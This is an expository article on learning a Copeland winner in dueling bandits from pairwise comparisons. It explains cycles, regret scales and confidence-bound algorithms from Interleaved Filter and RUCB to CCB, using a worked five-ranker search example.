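# Learning a Copeland winner from pairwise comparisons: regret, the number of winners and the gaps between options

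## Duels, cycles and the Copeland winner

In the dueling bandit problem in machine learning, an algorithm called the learner must find the best of several options by repeatedly comparing two at a time. It derives from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In that problem, a gambler faces K machines with unknown average payouts, pulls one lever per round, sees what it pays, and tries to earn nearly as much as someone who knew the best machine from the start. The options in both problems are called arms. In 2009, Yisong Yue, Thorsten Joachims and co-workers introduced the dueling version, in which the learner picks two arms each round and sees which one won, but no payout.

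Such a comparison is a duel. If one arm usually beats every other arm, few would dispute that it is the best. But duels can form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, and then "best" needs a definition. One candidate is the Copeland winner, an arm that usually beats the largest number of other arms. The rule comes from voting theory, where Ramon Llull described it in 1299 and Arthur Copeland independently proposed it in 1951.

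### Comparisons in place of scores

A win or a loss carries less information than a payout, so learning from duels only makes sense where payouts are missing or untrustworthy. The original case is search engines, where clicks are plentiful but hard to value. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked the eyes of people using a search engine and checked their clicks against manual relevance judgments. They found that clicks were biased, which makes them a poor absolute measure of relevance, but that relative preferences drawn from the same clicks were reasonably accurate on average. *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics* reports a similar result from the working search engine of the preprint archive arXiv. Paired tests reliably reflected search quality at the available sample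 sizes, while none of eight absolute measures did, including the number of clicks, how often users reworded a query and how often they abandoned the results.

Those paired tests use interleaving, which merges the result lists of two rankers (functions that order documents for a query) into one page and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result. One user with one query makes one duel. The advantage over an ordinary A/B test, which shows each ranker to a separate group of users, depends on how people click. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) found interleaving more efficient for users who tend to leave once they have clicked on the most relevant result. For simulated users with "perfect" clicking behavior, the difference in error rates was small or nil.

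Human judgments of text are the other obvious case. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write at three levels of quality, which gave them an intended order to check against. The attorneys produced 1,539 scores against a rubric, a checklist of criteria with points attached, and 1,530 pairwise choices. The order from the pairwise choices had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one (1 is perfect agreement). The rubric scores reached 0.150 and took more than twice as long. The gap is so large that some of it may be due to these particular rubrics. The advantage was much smaller for individual judgments, where pairwise choices had a win rate of 0.669 and rubric scores 0.542. So a single comparison is noisy even when an expert makes it, and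 much of the strength of comparisons comes from combining many of them.

Another weakness of scores is that people use the scale differently. In the aesthetic ratings behind *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' mean marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because they use no scale. They improved agreement modestly, with individual annotators' rankings correlating with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 when they chose between pairs and at 0.714 to 0.870 when they gave marks.

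### The preference matrix, and how it can go round in circles

For K arms, the preference matrix is the K-by-K table whose entry p_ij is the probability that arm i wins a duel against arm j. Every duel has a winner, so p_ji = 1 − p_ij and p_ii = 1/2. The learner sees only the results of duels, not the matrix. The usual assumption is that the probabilities stay fixed and the results are independent. The learner has K(K−1)/2 probabilities to learn about, one for each pair of arms, which is 10 for five arms and 9,180 for 136.

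Arm i beats arm j when p_ij is above 1/2, so an arm that beats another with p_ij = 0.519 still loses about 48% of their duels in the long run. The gap Δ_ij is the distance of p_ij from 1/2, and the smaller it is, the harder the pair is to tell apart. If the gap were zero, no number of duels would settle the comparison, so most of the theory assumes there are no ties.

Cycles can arise even when users are rational, because averaging over queries that each have a consistent order of preference can produce a cycle. Suppose a search engine gets three equally common kinds of query. From best to worst, the rankers are A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. On a random query, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The Marquis de Condorcet found this paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century.

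An arm that beats every other arm is a Condorcet winner, and the cycle above has none. A model that gives each arm a hidden quality score, or utility, and lets the arm with the higher score win more often cannot produce such a cycle, because scores put the arms in order. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) notes that most dueling bandit algorithms assume either a Condorcet winner or an underlying utility, and that both assumptions fail when preferences are cyclic.

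Whether a set of rankers has a Condorcet winner seems to depend on the users. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018; first appeared in 2015) compared 136 rankers from Microsoft search data using simulated clicks. The full set had a Condorcet winner when the simulated users wanted one particular page or clicked perfectly, but not when they kept reading to learn about several sides of a topic. For users of this last kind, the researchers also drew 10,000 random sets of rankers at each size, and the share with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) states that no Condorcet winner exists in MSLR-WEB10k, a dataset from the same Microsoft family, but this is probably too simple if the answer changes with the model of the user.

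*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) gives a matrix for five of these rankers, which is the example used from here on. Zoghi and colleagues had chosen these five because they have no Condorcet winner. The entry in row i and column j is p_ij.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.519 | 0.529 | 0.518 |
| Arm 2 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.530 | 0.539 |
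| Arm 3 | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.512 |
| Arm 4 | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Arm 5 | 0.482 | 0.461 | 0.488 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

The rows show that arm 1 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 2, and arm 2 beats arm 1. All three beat arms 4 and 5.

### Counting wins

The Copeland score of an arm is the number of other arms it beats. In the matrix above, arms 1, 2 and 3 score 3 each, arm 4 scores 1 because it narrowly beats arm 5, and arm 5 scores 0. A Copeland winner is an arm with the highest score. At least one always exists, and when there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner, with a score of K − 1.

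C is the number of Copeland winners, and each of them loses to L_C arms. If there is a Condorcet winner, C = 1 and L_C = 0. For the five rankers, C = 3 and L_C = 1.

If there are no ties, L_C limits C. The C winners form C(C−1)/2 pairs among themselves, and one winner in each pair loses. Each winner has at most L_C losses, so C(C−1)/2 is at most C times L_C, which gives C ≤ 2L_C + 1. The five rankers reach this limit, with three winners that have one loss each. In the sets of rankers that Zoghi and colleagues sampled, both C and L_C were generally much smaller than K. So a typical problem without a Condorcet winner still has only a few Copeland winners, each with a few losses.

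### Regret, in two scalings

Regret is the total the learner loses by not playing the best arm. In problems with a Condorcet winner, the regret of a duel is commonly defined as the average margin by which the best arm beats the two arms being compared, according to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018). This definition breaks down when preferences form a cycle. If arm 1 of the five rankers is treated as the best, playing arm 2 adds −0.016 to the regret, because arm 2 beats arm 1.

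Copeland regret charges by scores instead. Divide each arm's Copeland score by K − 1 to get the normalized score cpld, which lies between 0 and 1. For a duel between arms i and j, Zoghi and colleagues charge

2 cpld(winner) − cpld(i) − cpld(j),

where "winner" is any Copeland winner. Komiyama and colleagues count losses in place of wins. Writing L_i for the number of arms that beat arm i, they charge

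(L_i + L_j − 2L_C) / (2(K − 1)).

Without ties, an arm's wins and losses add up to K − 1, so regret on the second scale is exactly half of regret on the first. A duel between arm 1 and arm 4 of the five rankers has regret 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second. The worst choice, arm 5 against itself, has regret 1.5 or 0.75. The factor of two does not affect conclusions about how regret grows, but it matters when comparing constants between papers. Zoghi and colleagues do not use their own scale entirely consistently, because the proof of their main regret bound takes 1 as the maximum regret of a single duel, which is true only after the halving.

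On both scales, a duel adds no regret exactly when both arms are Copeland winners, whether they are two different winners or the same one twice. A duel between an arm and itself gives no information, since each side wins with probability 1/2, but a learner chooses such a duel when it stops experimenting and simply uses that arm. For a search engine, this would mean showing a results page that comes entirely from one ranker.

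Copeland regret does not depend on the margins between arms. Arm 4 adds the same regret per duel whether its probability of beating arm 1 is just below one half or far below it, and some researchers criticize the approach for this. The exact formula for regret matters less. Zoghi and colleagues bound the number of duels that involve a non-winner, and Komiyama and colleagues require only that the regret per duel is finite, depends only on the Copeland scores and is zero when two winners duel. Their results would carry over with little change to a rule that assigned a regret of 1 to every duel involving a non-winner.

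### What it costs to settle one pair

Suppose arm i beats arm j with a gap of Δ, and the learner duels them n times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance that arm i has won half or fewer of those duels at no more than exp(−2nΔ²). To push that chance down to 1/T, where T is the total number of duels in the run, the learner needs

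n = ln T / (2Δ²).

In a run of a million duels, ln T is about 13.8, so resolving a gap of 0.1 takes about 690 duels and resolving a gap of 0.003 takes about 770,000, most of the run. Halving the gap quadruples the number of duels needed. The length of the run matters far less, since going from one million duels to two million adds only about 35 to the 690.

If a learner's chance of committing to the wrong arm is at most 1/T in a run of T rounds, it loses at most one round to that mistake in expectation, however long the run. With a test of fixed length, the expected loss grows in proportion to T. Suppose a learner duels two arms 100 times, with a gap of 0.1 between them, then commits to whichever won more. The weaker arm comes out ahead about one time in fifty, which means some 21,000 expected rounds on the wrong arm in a run of a million rounds, and ten times as many in a run of ten million.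 Busa-Fekete and colleagues give this as the standard argument for learners that explore first and then commit.

That shows ln T is enough. It is also necessary, at least for a learner that has to cope with every possible matrix, and the argument turns on how easily one coin passes for another. Statisticians measure this with the KL divergence. Between a coin of bias p and a fair one it is

d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

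and the chance that n tosses of the first look like tosses of a coin just on the other side of fair is roughly exp(−n d). Now take a pair of arms whose reversal would change the winner, and a learner that duels them only 0.9 ln T / d times. With probability around T^(−0.9) the results look as they would if the preference ran the other way. So if the preference really does run the other way, the learner has a chance of about that size of seeing results that send it to the wrong arm for most of the run, at an expected cost of about T times T^(−0.9), which is T^0.1. That is a power of T, and a strongly consistent learner is by definition one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every preference matrix. Such a learner has to duel the pair about ln T / d times. Komiyama and colleagues put the requirement this way: at round t the learner must know a Copeland winner with an error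 risk of about 1/t.

The divergence d is never less than 2Δ² and is almost equal to it for small gaps, so ln T / d and ln T / (2Δ²) give nearly the same number of duels. At a gap of 0.1, they give 686 and 691 duels, and at a gap of 0.4, they give 38 and 43. Since most gaps in search data are tiny, ln T / (2Δ²) is a good working estimate.

In practice, the learner doesn't know the gap, so it can't compute n in advance. Instead, it keeps a confidence interval, the observed share of wins plus or minus a half-width of about √(ln T / (2n)), and treats the pair as settled once the interval excludes 1/2. This typically happens near the n above. In an unlucky run, the observed share is off by a full half-width, and the pair is guaranteed to be settled only after four times as many duels.

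### The price list for five rankers

The table below shows the formula's results for the five rankers with T = 1,000,000. The regret column uses the scale of Zoghi and colleagues, on which values are twice as large as on the other scale.

| Pair | Gap | Duels to settle | Regret per duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 beats 5 | 0.039 | 4,500 | 0.75 |
| 2 beats 4 | 0.030 | 7,700 | 0.5 |
| 1 beats 4 | 0.029 | 8,200 | 0.5 |
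| 1 beats 3 | 0.019 | 19,000 | 0 |
| 3 beats 2 | 0.019 | 19,000 | 0 |
| 1 beats 5 | 0.018 | 21,000 | 0.75 |
| 2 beats 1 | 0.016 | 27,000 | 0 |
| 3 beats 5 | 0.012 | 48,000 | 0.75 |
| 3 beats 4 | 0.004 | 430,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 beats 5 | 0.003 | 770,000 | 1.25 |

Settling all ten pairs would take about 1.35 million duels, more than the run contains. The cycle among arms 1, 2 and 3 is easier to handle because its pairs are not too close to settle, and duels among the three arms add no regret since all three are Copeland winners.

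Nearly all the regret comes from the last two rows. Arms 4 and 5 have the smallest gap in the matrix, Δ_min = 0.003, and playing them against each other also incurs the most regret per duel, because both arms are poor. Their result doesn't affect the set of winners. If arm 5 turned out to beat arm 4, their scores would swap from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, and arms 1, 2 and 3 would still be the winners with 3 each. The result between arms 3 and 4 matters slightly more, since a reversal would drop arm 3's score to 2, but arms 1 and 2 would still be winners. So nearly nine tenths of those 1.35 million duels would go to two pairs whose results don't affect whether arm 1 or arm 2 is a Copeland winner.

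## 2009 to 2014: learners that need an undefeated arm, and learners that test every pair

The first dueling bandit algorithms could skip most pairs because their designers assumed that the arms were ranked. In *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) assumed that each arm beats every arm ranked below it, and that the gaps meet two conditions. For any three arms ranked i above j above k, the gap Δ_ik must be at least the larger of Δ_ij and Δ_jk (strong stochastic transitivity) and at most their sum (the stochastic triangle inequality).

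Of the ten triples that the five rankers form, only arms 1, 2 and 4 satisfy both conditions. One triple is the cycle, four others break the transitivity condition, and four break the triangle inequality. For example, arm 3 beats arm 2 by 0.019 and arm 2 beats arm 4 by 0.030, but arm 3 beats arm 4 by only 0.004, which breaks the transitivity condition.

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, picks a reference arm and duels it against all the others in turn. When the confidence interval for a pair excludes 1/2, the algorithm eliminates the loser. If the reference arm loses, the arm that beat it becomes the new reference and duels the remaining arms. Once only one arm is left, the algorithm plays it against itself for the rest of the run. Eliminating arms this way is safe if they have a consistent order, since an arm that beats the reference also beats everything the reference has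 eliminated, but it is not safe if they form a cycle. Suppose Interleaved Filter starts with arm 1 of the five rankers as the reference. Arm 1 will most likely eliminate arms 4, 3 and 5, then lose to arm 2. The algorithm then settles on arm 2, even though it has already eliminated the only arm that beats arm 2.

Under the ordering assumptions, Interleaved Filter's expected regret is at most a constant times K log T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. This is the older kind of regret, which depends on margins. Deciding which of two arms is better when their gap is Δ takes about ln T / (2Δ²) duels. Each duel adds regret on the order of Δ, so the total for the pair is on the order of log T / Δ. Copeland regret does not depend on margins, so the 1/Δ² factor remains.

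*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) loosened the conditions by requiring them only for triples that include the best arm. It also relaxed the transitivity condition by a factor γ, so that γΔ_ik only has to be at least as large as the larger of the other two gaps. The algorithm takes the arm with the fewest duels so far and plays it against a random remaining arm. It keeps a single win rate for each arm across all opponents, and drops an arm once another arm's rate is significantly higher.

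The regret bound contains γ to the seventh power, and the user has to supply γ. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) reports measured γ values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search rankers. Raised to the seventh power, those values are about 63,000, 28 million and 530 billion. If the user sets γ too low, the algorithm may settle on the arm with the best average win rate even though another arm beats it.

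### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Data from the same 64 rankers supported a weaker assumption, that a Condorcet winner exists. Each ranker orders documents by a single feature in LETOR, a standard search dataset. In the published version of *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) calculated that a random subset of the rankers would have a Condorcet winner more than 97% of the time at every subset size. The share of subsets with a complete order fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Cycles were common, but most were among arms that lost to an arm outside the cycle.

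So the researchers assumed a Condorcet winner and nothing else. Their algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), also doesn't need to know the length of the run, unlike the two before it. For every ordered pair it computes an optimistic estimate of p_ij,

u_ij = (share of duels that i has won against j) + √(α ln t / n_ij),

where t is the current round, n_ij is the number of duels between i and j so far, and α is a setting above 1/2. Pairs that have never dueled count as above 1/2, and u_ii is fixed at 1/2. Each round then goes as follows.

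1. RUCB lists the candidates, meaning the arms whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every other arm. These are the arms that could still be undefeated.
2. It picks a champion from the list. If there is only one candidate, RUCB picks it and remembers it as the presumed best. If there are several and one of them is the presumed best, that arm gets the job half the time and the others share the remaining half. If the list is empty, RUCB picks any arm at random. A presumed best that falls off the list loses its status.
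3. It picks as opponent the arm d with the highest u_dc against the champion c. The champion itself is eligible, at exactly 1/2, so it plays itself only when every other arm's optimistic estimate against it is below 1/2.
4. It runs the duel and updates the counts.

RUCB uses optimistic estimates for the champion in step 1 and for the opponent in step 3. As a result, it keeps testing a promising arm until there is strong evidence that no other arm beats it.

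The proof first limits how often any one pair can duel. Let arm 1 be the Condorcet winner, and let Δ_i be the gap by which it beats arm i. Suppose arm i is the champion and arm j the opponent at a time t when all the confidence intervals are correct. Since arm i is a candidate, u_ij is at least 1/2. Since arm j was chosen as the opponent, its upper bound against i is at least as high as arm 1's, which is at least 1/2 + Δ_i. The interval for arm i against arm j therefore stretches from 1/2 − Δ_i or lower up to at least 1/2, so its width is at least Δ_i. After n duels the width is 2√(α ln t / n), so n can be at most 4α ln t / Δ_i². Summing over all pairs gives a regret bound of order K² log T, the strongest bound in the 2013 version.

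The presumed best, new in 2014, removes a factor of K from the regret that grows with T. At some point arm 1 plays itself, which means that every other arm has fallen off the list. Arm 1 then becomes the presumed best and keeps that status as long as the intervals are correct. Its duels with each other arm j are limited to about 4α ln T / Δ_j², which leaves K − 1 limits to add up. Arm 1 now has at least an even chance of being champion in each round, so rounds with another champion are, on average, at most about as common as these duels. The regret that grows with T is therefore of order K log T. The regret from the period before arm 1 takes over adds a term that does not depend on T and grows roughly as K².

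This result surprised the researchers, because a preference matrix has about K²/2 unknown entries and one would expect a learner to have to estimate all of them. It matches a lower bound that Yue and colleagues had proved for problems in which the best arm beats all the others by the same gap.

If arm 3 is removed from the five rankers, arm 2 beats arms 1, 4 and 5 and is a Condorcet winner. By the formula for settling one pair, its three pairs need about 39,000 duels in a run of a million. Settling all six pairs among the four arms would need about 840,000, of which 770,000 would go to comparing arms 4 and 5, so most of the saving comes from not having to settle that pair.

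In simulations on 16, 32 and 64 of the LETOR rankers, RUCB's average regret after 4.5 million rounds was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, the best earlier method. RUCB's worst run out of 100 had lower regret than Condorcet SAVAGE's best. Beat the Mean's regret was still growing in proportion to T when the runs ended.

The theorem doesn't explain these numbers, though. The researchers ran RUCB with α = 0.51, and the guarantee only starts once t passes

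C(δ) = ((4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ))^(1/(2α − 1)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 16 arms and δ = 0.1, that is 7,680 rounds if α = 1. At α = 0.51 the exponent is 50, and the guarantee starts after about 10²⁵⁶ rounds. RUCB worked well at a setting where its proof says nothing about any run that anyone could carry out.

### RUCB in a cycle

In the earlier search-engine cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. RUCB starts with all three as candidates. In a run of a million rounds, about 250 duels per pair are enough to push the losing option's optimistic estimate below 1/2. Each option loses to one of the others, so RUCB then has no candidates left.

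Because the list is empty, RUCB picks a champion at random. If it picks A, the opponent is C, the arm with the highest estimate against A. A would play itself only if C's estimate dropped below 1/2, but C's true probability of winning is 2/3. The same is true of the other two champions, so RUCB keeps dueling different arms forever, and more data only strengthens the evidence that no arm is undefeated.

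In this cycle, the Copeland regret is zero because all three arms are Copeland winners. When there are also losing arms, RUCB incurs regret because a random champion can be any arm. On the five rankers, RUCB needs tens of thousands of duels to settle the cycle among arms 1, 2 and 3. After that, arm 4 is the champion in one round out of five, usually against arm 1 or 2, with a regret of 0.5 on the larger of the two scales. Arm 5 is the champion equally often, usually against arm 2, with a regret of 0.75. The regret therefore averages about 0.25 per round and continues at that rate indefinitely.

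In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB on a five-ranker problem of this kind. RUCB's regret grew linearly, and they cut off its curve so that the other algorithms' curves would fit on the plot.

### Testing every pair

Three algorithms from 2013 and 2014 work without a Condorcet winner. Urvoy, Clerot and colleagues (2013) introduced SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis of VAriables for Generic Exploration) in *Generic Exploration and K-armed Voting Bandits*. They designed it for preferences from a mixed crowd and for any rule that picks a winner from a preference matrix. SAVAGE samples the matrix entries until the remaining uncertainty can no longer change the answer. It can handle the Copeland rule, among others. Condorcet SAVAGE, the version used in RUCB's experiments, duels random pairs of the remaining arms and removes an arm once it has clearly lost to another.

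Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013), in *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*, studied how to find the best few arms under the Copeland rule or either of two others. Their algorithm, Preference-Based Racing (PBR), starts with every pair active and duels each active pair once per pass. It drops a pair when the pair's confidence interval excludes 1/2, or when it has already classified both arms as in or out of the top group.

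*PAC Rank Elicitation through Adaptive Sampling of Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Hüllermeier, 2014) introduces RankEl, which is designed to recover a ranking of all the arms, with some error allowed. One of its scores is a version of the Copeland score that counts a win only if the margin is large enough.

PBR's guarantee shows where the cost comes from. After n duels of a pair, its confidence interval has a half-width of

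√( ln(2K² n_max / δ) / (2n) ),

where n_max is the most duels any pair may have. By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval this wide misses the true p_ij with probability at most δ / (K² n_max). There are fewer than K² ordered pairs and at most n_max values of n, so the chance that any interval is ever wrong is at most δ. The expected number of duels for a pair with gap Δ_ij is then at most about

ln(2K² n_max / δ) / (2Δ_ij²).

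To turn this into a regret bound, set δ to 1/T, so that committing to a wrong arm costs only a constant on average. No pair can have more than T duels, so n_max can be T as well, and the logarithm becomes 2 ln T + ln(2K²). Up to a constant, then, each pair costs log T / Δ_ij². None costs more than log T / Δ_min², there are K(K − 1)/2 of them, and each duel has bounded regret. The total is of order

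K² log T / Δ_min².

With 136 arms there are 9,180 pairs. Even if every gap were 0.1, which is large for search rankers, testing every pair would take about 6.3 million duels, using the simple estimate of 690 duels per pair for a run of one million duels. At a gap of 0.01 it would take about 630 million. An undefeated arm is in only 135 pairs, and testing those at a gap of 0.1 would take about 93,000 duels.

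PBR can do better than this worst-case bound. On the five rankers, it can rule out arms 4 and 5 before it has settled the duel between them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested PBR on ten seasons of results from the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, looking for the best three of eight teams. It was about as accurate as dueling all pairs equally often and used roughly a tenth as many comparisons. But their theorem does not account for the duels that PBR skips. SAVAGE's bound can also include every pair, even when a Condorcet winner is assumed. If the best arm beats all the others by the same gap Δ, the bound for Condorcet SAVAGE adds up to K(K − 1)/2 times log T / Δ².

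### How often there is an undefeated arm

Of the two, RUCB was the sensible choice in 2014. It had far lower regret, and its only requirement, an undefeated arm, seemed to be met more than 97% of the time.

Among the 136 rankers from Microsoft's search data, larger subsets had a Condorcet winner less often for simulated users who keep reading, and the full set had none. Zoghi and colleagues built the matrix behind this result from 400,000 simulated comparisons per pair, or about 3.7 billion in all.

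Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the five-ranker cycle. An estimate of p_ij from 400,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.0008, and the narrowest gap in the cycle is 0.016, twenty times that. The 2014 evidence is more vulnerable to noise. With 4,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error is about 0.008, and a true gap of 0.008 comes out with the wrong sign about one time in six. Some of the cycles in the LETOR data may therefore be artifacts.

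The two studies used different datasets, but the difference in results probably has more to do with the simulated users. The LETOR study simulated people looking for one particular page, and under that click model the full Microsoft set also has a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues guess that people who read further down the list respond to more of the differences between rankers, which gives preferences more chances to form cycles.

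This result is still limited to simulated clicks under one of three click models, and to rankers that each use a single feature, so it doesn't show how often a company's own candidate rankers will form a cycle. But a learner that doesn't rely on an undefeated arm loses only some efficiency when there is one, whereas RUCB's regret keeps growing when there isn't. Zoghi and colleagues pointed out that each comparison in industry is a costly live experiment, and that a method that might never reach a decision is unacceptable there.

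Researchers have kept working on the Condorcet case, for example in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026). Zoghi and colleagues instead adapted RUCB into the Copeland Confidence Bound, which was meant to keep the K log T growth without needing an undefeated arm.

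## 2015: the Copeland Confidence Bound algorithm

Zoghi and colleagues introduced the Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) algorithm in 2015. It changes the two rules that make RUCB fail when arms beat each other in a cycle. Its candidates are the arms that might still have the most wins, and there is always at least one. When CCB picks an opponent, it leaves out any arm that has clearly beaten the champion.

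### How CCB picks a pair

For every ordered pair, CCB computes RUCB's optimistic estimate u_ij and a matching pessimistic one,

l_ij = (share of duels that i has won against j) − √(α ln t / n_ij).

For an arm against itself, both estimates are 1/2. Arm i has a confirmed loss to arm j if u_ij is below 1/2, and a confirmed win if l_ij is above 1/2. If 1/2 lies between the two estimates, the pair is open.

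An arm's optimistic score is the number of other arms it might still beat, which is K − 1 minus its number of confirmed losses. Its pessimistic score is its number of confirmed wins. CCB picks its champion from the arms with the highest optimistic score, which are those with the fewest confirmed losses.

The opponent is the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the champion, among those without a confirmed win over it. Zoghi and colleagues describe the opponent as the arm likely to discredit the idea that the champion is a Copeland winner. The champion is also eligible, with an estimate of exactly 1/2 against itself, so it plays itself once none of its pairs is open.

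Suppose arm 1 of the five rankers has a confirmed loss to arm 2 and confirmed wins over arms 3, 4 and 5. RUCB would compare arm 1 with arm 2 again, because arm 2 has the highest optimistic estimate against arm 1. CCB excludes arm 2, and the other three arms have optimistic estimates below 1/2, so it compares arm 1 with itself and adds no regret.

A closed pair eventually opens again, because the term α ln t grows with time and widens the pair's confidence interval while the pair isn't dueling. Between round one million and round two million, ln t rises by about 5%, so each pair needs about 5% more duels to stay closed. The regret therefore keeps growing with ln T.

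### Shortlists and resets

With these rules alone, regret could still grow as K² log T, because nearly all K arms may be non-winners and each one that becomes champion might be compared with all K − 1 other arms. Each of those pairs could be compared a number of times proportional to log T. But L_C + 1 confirmed losses are enough to push a non-winner's optimistic score below the winners' scores. For each non-winner, CCB therefore stores a few arms that beat it and reuses them as its opponents.

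Besides the duel results, CCB stores a shortlist of possible winners (all K arms at first), a shortlist of strong opponents for each arm (empty at first), and an estimate of how many losses a winner has (K at first). At the start of every round, it updates them as follows.

1. If an arm has a confirmed win over an arm on its own list of strong opponents, the entry was wrong. CCB then resets all the lists and the estimate to their starting values.
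2. If an arm's optimistic score is below some other arm's pessimistic score, CCB removes it from the shortlist of possible winners. It fills that arm's opponent list with all the arms that have confirmed wins over it, unless the list already has the right length, which is the estimate plus one. If no possible winners remain, CCB resets everything.
3. If an arm with the highest optimistic score has no open pairs, CCB knows its exact score and treats it as a winner. It adds the arm to the shortlist of possible winners, empties its opponent list and sets the estimate to its number of losses. It then cuts the other arms' opponent lists to the estimate plus one, dropping the surplus at random, and empties any list that is shorter.

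CCB then picks the pair to duel. With probability 1/4, it duels a random open pair from the opponent lists, if there is one. Otherwise it picks a champion as described above, and with probability 2/3 it chooses only among top scorers that are also on the shortlist of possible winners, if there are any. It then picks the opponent from the champion's own list with probability 1/2, and otherwise from all the arms. A confirmed winner has an empty list, and the pseudocode does not specify an opponent for that case, so an implementation has to choose from all the arms.

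The random tests are meant to catch mistakes. Early on, a few lucky wins can put a weak arm on another arm's opponent list. If CCB never dueled that pair again, the error could last for the rest of the run.

On the five rankers, the estimate should settle at 1 because each winner has one loss. Arms 4 and 5 then each have a list of two opponents, most likely arms 1 and 2.

### The loss that eliminates an arm

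As long as the confidence intervals are correct, a true winner has at most L_C confirmed losses, so its optimistic score never falls below K − 1 − L_C. A non-winner can be champion only if its optimistic score is at least as high, so it must also have at most L_C confirmed losses. Without ties, every non-winner loses to at least L_C + 1 arms, and once CCB has confirmed L_C + 1 of those losses, the arm can no longer be champion.

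The losses with the largest gaps take the fewest comparisons to confirm. Arm 4 loses to arm 2 by 0.030, to arm 1 by 0.029 and to arm 3 by 0.004. Confirming the first two losses is enough to rule out arm 4, so CCB can skip confirming the third, which would take far more comparisons, and can leave the near-tie between arms 4 and 5 unresolved.

Zoghi and colleagues build this into the definition of the gaps. For a non-winner i, the refined gap Δ*_i is the (L_C + 1)-th largest gap among its losses. The five rankers have L_C = 1, so it is the second largest: 0.029 for arm 4 and 0.018 for arm 5. For a winner, Δ*_i is zero. For a pair with arm i as champion and arm j as opponent, the refined gap is

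- Δ*_ij = Δ*_i + Δ_ij if arm i beats arm j,
- Δ*_ij = the larger of Δ*_i and Δ_ij if arm j beats arm i.

The refined gap is never smaller than the plain gap, and it can be much larger for near-ties between two poor arms. The next table gives both gaps for every pair with arm 4 or 5 as champion. The proof below shows that each pair has at most 4α ln T divided by the squared gap duels, and the last two columns give this limit for α = 1 and a run of a million rounds.

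| Champion | Opponent | Plain gap | Refined gap | Limit, plain gap | Limit, refined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 61,000 | 61,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 3,450,000 | 66,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 6,140,000 | 54,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 171,000 | 171,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 384,000 | 171,000 |
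| 5 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 6,140,000 | 171,000 |

The refined gaps cut the total from about 16.5 million duels to 0.8 million. Most of the difference comes from arms 4 and 5, the closest pair in the matrix.

### The proof: a limit for each pair

The proof starts by limiting how often any one pair can duel. Suppose a non-winner i is champion, arm j is its opponent, and every confidence interval contains the true probability. Then u_ij is at least p_ij. It is also at least 1/2, because CCB excludes any opponent with a confirmed win over the champion.

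The bound on the lower end of the interval comes from the L_C + 1 arms that beat arm i by the largest gaps. At most L_C of them have confirmed wins over arm i, because otherwise arm i would not be champion. So at least one of them, arm k, was available as an opponent. Arm k beats arm i by at least Δ*_i, so l_ik is at most 1/2 − Δ*_i. CCB chose arm j over arm k, so arm j's optimistic estimate against arm i was at least as high as arm k's. Therefore l_ij is at most l_ik, and so at most 1/2 − Δ*_i.

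The interval for p_ij therefore runs from 1/2 − Δ*_i or lower up to at least 1/2, or up to p_ij if arm i beats arm j. Its width is at least Δ*_ij. After n duels the width is 2√(α ln t / n), so

n ≤ 4α ln T / (Δ*_ij)².

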